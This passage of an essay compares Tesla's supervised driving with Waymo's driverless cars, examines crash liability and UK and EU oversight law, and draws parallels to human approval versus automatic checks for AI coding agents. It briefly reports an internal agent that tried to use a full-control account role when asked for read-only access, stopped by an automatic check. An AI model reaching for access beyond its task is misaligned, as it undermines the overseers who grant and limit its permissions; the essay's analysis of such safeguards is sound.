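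Tesla's supervised cars also do well by Tesla's own count. Its customers had one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD on, compared with one per 2.2 million when they drove by hand with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, and one per 855,000 when they drove by hand without them. The European figures, which EVWire reports, give about the same rate as the American ones, but they include only 12 collisions, so the true rate could be half as high or nearly twice as high.

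Comparing the safety of Waymo's and Tesla's approaches requires figures that measure the same thing. The closest match is collisions that set off an airbag in the company's own car, which is roughly what Tesla means by a major collision. Waymo has about one of these per 20 million miles, and Tesla has one per 5.3 million. Waymo also publishes a rate of one per 3.4 million miles, but it includes crashes where only another vehicle's airbag went off. Comparing Tesla's figure with that rate would make Tesla look safer.

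Even the most closely matched Waymo and Tesla figures are hard to compare. Waymo's covers city streets but not motorways, while more than half of Tesla's miles are on motorways, where crashes per mile are rarer, so Waymo's lead is more impressive than it looks. But Waymo chooses where it operates, while Tesla's customers use FSD almost anywhere. The biggest difference is that Tesla's figure measures the car and its driver together, rather than the car alone as Waymo's does.

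The comparison with the average American is the weakest of Tesla's claims, because newer cars are safer whoever drives them. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, calls the company's report "marketing puffery" and points out that the average car in that comparison is more than 12 years old.

Comparing Teslas with Teslas avoids that problem. In Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of evidence for European regulators, FSD has 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than manual driving with active safety features, depending on the type of road. But Tesla lists factors it couldn't control for, including traffic, weather, time of day and how complicated the driving was. Drivers can leave FSD off in a snowstorm or take over before a difficult junction, and those harder miles then count as manual driving.

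*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal filings on Tesla crashes so heavily redacted that outsiders can learn little from them. NHTSA has been investigating since October 2025 whether cars using FSD run red lights and drive on the wrong side of the road. Its opening summary, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents among an estimated 2.9 million cars.

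Tesla's driverless taxis are the real test of whether supervised miles lead to unsupervised driving. Tesla began removing the safety monitors from these cars on 22 January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of the company, reports 24 crashes since then, or about one per 80,000 miles. Fortune (2026) used a similar rate for the earlier, monitored taxis to calculate that they crashed about four times as often as human drivers. But companies have to report any contact that causes damage, while people don't report most of their small scrapes. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, no vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph.

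Tesla's method has led to some driverless travel, though less than 1% as much as Waymo's, and Tesla began that travel with a small taxi service, as Waymo did. This counts against the strongest form of the canyon argument, which holds that partial automation never leads to driverless travel. It doesn't show that selling supervised driving to the public was necessary, because Waymo has provided more driverless travel without doing so.

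### Advice from a distance

Waymo's cars can still get help from people. In an unclear situation, a car can send a question to a remote assistant, who looks at the scene and answers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that assistants don't watch any car continuously and that the car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Half worked in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). No assistant steers a moving car. Only a response team in the United States, which deals with crashes and other incidents, could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

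A remote assistant is not a backup in the way a Level 3 user is, because the car has to keep itself safe while it waits for an answer. Some companies design their cars to pull over if the connection fails. The assistant doesn't have to notice problems or react within seconds, so in this respect the job is closer to that of the analyst with a page of disputed refunds.

It is unclear how much the cars depend on this help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies the office asked, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Waymo's staffing does limit how much help each ride can get. Seventy people on duty at all times work about 706,000 minutes a week, and the cars give 400,000 rides a week, so the average ride can't use more than about 1.8 minutes of staff time. The real figure is surely much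 lower, since staff spend part of each shift waiting for questions.

Remote assistants can also give wrong advice. The companies assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore a dangerous suggestion, but the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. A car that asks for help because it is unsure may not be able to recognize a bad answer.

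Tesla lets remote staff not only advise its taxis but also drive them at up to 10 mph. Motorhead counts five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since the safety monitors left. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the operator took over. A remote driver has to take over from the automation just as a driver in the seat does, but over a video link.

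### Replacing the approver

A company that uses AI agents can remove the human approver in a similar way, but it has to replace the approver with another safeguard. It can limit the agent's permissions, much as Waymo limits where its cars drive. Alternatively, it can make the agent's actions reversible or use an automatic check to stop dangerous ones before they happen.

Reversibility is probably the most underrated of these. Suppose the shop's agent has a 1% chance each week of wrecking the order database, and rebuilding it takes 5,000 minutes. With no safeguard, the shop loses an average of 50 minutes a week. A programmer who catches dangerous commands as rarely as Anthropic's paid testers did would reduce that to 43 minutes, and a check that catches 89% of them would reduce it to 5.5. If the shop keeps a copy that it can restore in an hour, the average loss is 0.6 minutes even if nobody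 checks the agent's commands. But a copy doesn't help if the agent has sent customers' addresses to a stranger. To prevent that, the shop has to withhold permission or stop the action in time.

Permissions matter because an agent may use more access than its task needs. Anthropic describes an internal agent asked to set up read-only access to billing records. It tried to use a role with full control of the account, and an automatic check stopped it. If the agent had been unable to assign that role, the check would not have been needed.

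When Anthropic made automatic checking the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it took the user out of most of these decisions. Besides its experiment with testers, Anthropic looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. It had a model grade each one on how much harm it contained and how clearly the user had asked for it. The model graded 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Serious harm meant anything at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The rate was lower with the automatic check at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

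This is encouraging because it comes from real work and agrees with the experiment. But the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 1,000 sessions of each kind and 6 in each group ended in serious harm, so the two methods were equally safe. If the safety systems flagged all the harmful sessions, plus 89 harmless ones in the manual group and 244 in the other, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in the manual group and 2.4% in the other. Anthropic doesn't say what proportion of each kind of session it flagged, so readers can't rule this out or work out how often either method leads to harm in ordinary use.

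The users in the two groups may also have differed, because nobody assigned them at random and in May and June people still had to choose the automatic check. Programmers who worked on live systems may have kept the prompts because they had more to lose, and their mistakes would have been more likely to count as serious. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, which probably leaves out many companies with sensitive code. The grades came from a model and can be wrong about how much damage an action did or what the user wanted. Some of these problems could also have made the benefit look smaller than it was.

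Anthropic could settle much of this by randomly giving some new users the automatic check and others the prompts, and counting the cases of serious harm in all their sessions. Serious harm is rare, so the test would need many sessions, but Anthropic has enough of them.

Anthropic hasn't removed the person completely. If the check keeps blocking the agent's actions, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic also still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. That advice is sensible because the check misses some dangerous commands, but it is hard to reconcile with the testers' results unless people read much more carefully when they know the stakes are high. A programmer who reviews one release a week probably does, but one who gets fifty prompts during the release may not.

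Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. Companies that sell agents have no such benchmark, because nobody has counted how many times per thousand tasks office workers delete the wrong table or email the wrong client.

### The moral crumple zone

If a machine with a human backup fails, the backup is the easiest person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France 447, after which the pilots' mistakes got more attention than the automation that had left them confused.

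The Tempe crash is the best-known case in driving. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The company also reached a settlement with members of the victim's family. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

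The case only partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez had some control, since she could have watched the road instead of her phone, and an attentive driver would probably have seen the pedestrian in time to respond. But she had no say in Uber's decisions to put one person in the car instead of two and to switch off Volvo's emergency braking. Those decisions made her the last safeguard, and she was the only one who faced criminal charges.

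A jury in Miami divided the blame differently. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, an older and simpler system than FSD. He dropped his phone, and while he bent down to look for it, the car went through a junction at about 62 mph. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee alone, arguing that he had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator.

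In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee, according to CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla's appeal in $243 million Autopilot fatality case*. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

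Tesla has appealed, and U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a court shouldn't punish a company so heavily for an accident that was mainly the driver's fault, which is the objection most relevant to human backups. The Chamber objects that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also back Tesla, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026). They want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce Tesla's bill to about $172 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation.

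The foundation is right that McGee was mainly at fault, but this doesn't settle whether Tesla deserved punishment, because a carmaker can sometimes foresee a driver's carelessness and do something about it. Google had seen its own employees be careless in much the same way in 2012.

### Where Britain draws the line

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle in advance who is responsible for a crash. A car can count as self-driving only if it is at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver and nobody has to monitor it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised car drives. Anyone on board who can take over is the "user-in-charge". They can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but they are still responsible for things like insurance. If the car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes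 on these other duties.

The user-in-charge must respond to a transition demand. The car must give them enough time to prepare, and once that time runs out they are responsible for the driving again. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the car's insurer pays an injured person first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, so the injured person doesn't have to wait until someone works out who was at fault.

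This would protect somebody who was reading email in a Level 3 car, but it wouldn't have helped Vasquez or McGee, whose cars wouldn't have counted as self-driving because both drivers had to watch the road. The Act does address one way such drivers get into trouble, by making it an offence to market a car so that people are likely to think it can drive itself when it can't. In December 2025 a California judge ruled that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively, as Senator Edward J. Markey's office noted in a letter to NHTSA. Most of the British system is not yet in force, and in 2025 the government planned to complete it in the second half of 2027.

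### What the law requires of people who oversee AI

The nearest equivalent for AI in general is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight. It applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. It would not normally cover the shop's programming agent or the analyst's quarterly reports.

Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

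These duties, and the fines for breaching them, fall mainly on the companies. This makes it harder for a company to shift the blame for a failure onto a powerless employee, because giving someone a stop button and no time to think would not count as effective oversight. The requirement about over-reliance is the weak point. Google's volunteers had promised in writing to watch the road all the time, and some still didn't, so a warning about complacency may meet the legal requirement without making the overseer notice more.

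Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Under those dates, a company that uses AI to rank applicants doesn't yet have to meet Article 14, but it must still obey existing laws on discrimination and data protection.

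Other rules determine who pays when an agent causes a loss. A company generally can't avoid liability by blaming its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In the EU, a revised directive on product liability counts software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injuries and damage to private property without proving negligence. It doesn't cover a company's lost profits or damage to its business data, which are the most likely losses from a bad fix to the online shop. The shop would have to rely on its contract with the agent's supplier, and software contracts usually limit what the supplier must pay.

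### How liability affects the level

Liability also affects which level of automation a company chooses to sell. In its evidence for European regulators, Tesla describes the automation level as "fundamentally a delineation of responsibility" and says FSD's driver "retains full responsibility" for supervising. If the Benavides verdict stands, calling a system Level 2 doesn't shift all the cost of its failures to the driver.

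The share of crash damage a company pays for affects how well it protects people from inattention. Suppose supervised cars each cause $1,000 of crash damage a year, and a better driver-monitoring camera would prevent $200 of it at a cost of $50, so the camera is worth having. If the company pays for only 10% of the damage, the camera saves it $20, and it has no financial reason to fit one unless customers or regulators insist. If it pays for a third, as Tesla's share was in Miami, the camera saves it $67 and it will fit one.

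The same share affects whether the company removes the driver. Suppose it would pay for all the damage its driverless cars caused, which also came to $1,000 per car each year. A company that used to pay 10% would pay $900 more per car, while one that used to pay a third would pay $667 more. Either would remove the driver only if customers paid enough extra or if the driverless cars crashed less. A company that pays little for failures under supervision therefore has a reason to keep a human backup long after the machine can work without one.

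Higher liability could also lead a company to withdraw a supervised system that prevents more crashes than it causes. This is the best version of the argument from Tesla's supporters that large awards discourage useful innovation. Whether it would happen depends on how much safer supervised driving is, and Tesla's figures can't show that yet.

Suppliers of AI agents face the same incentives, but contracts usually set their share of the losses. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand is sound, but it leaves those decisions with the customer. A large customer could ask for different terms, such as the supplier paying for losses when an agent exceeds its permissions and the customer paying for losses caused by its own bad instructions. Telling these losses apart would require a log of what the agent did, and in Wu and colleagues' survey only a fifth of developers kept or checked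 one.
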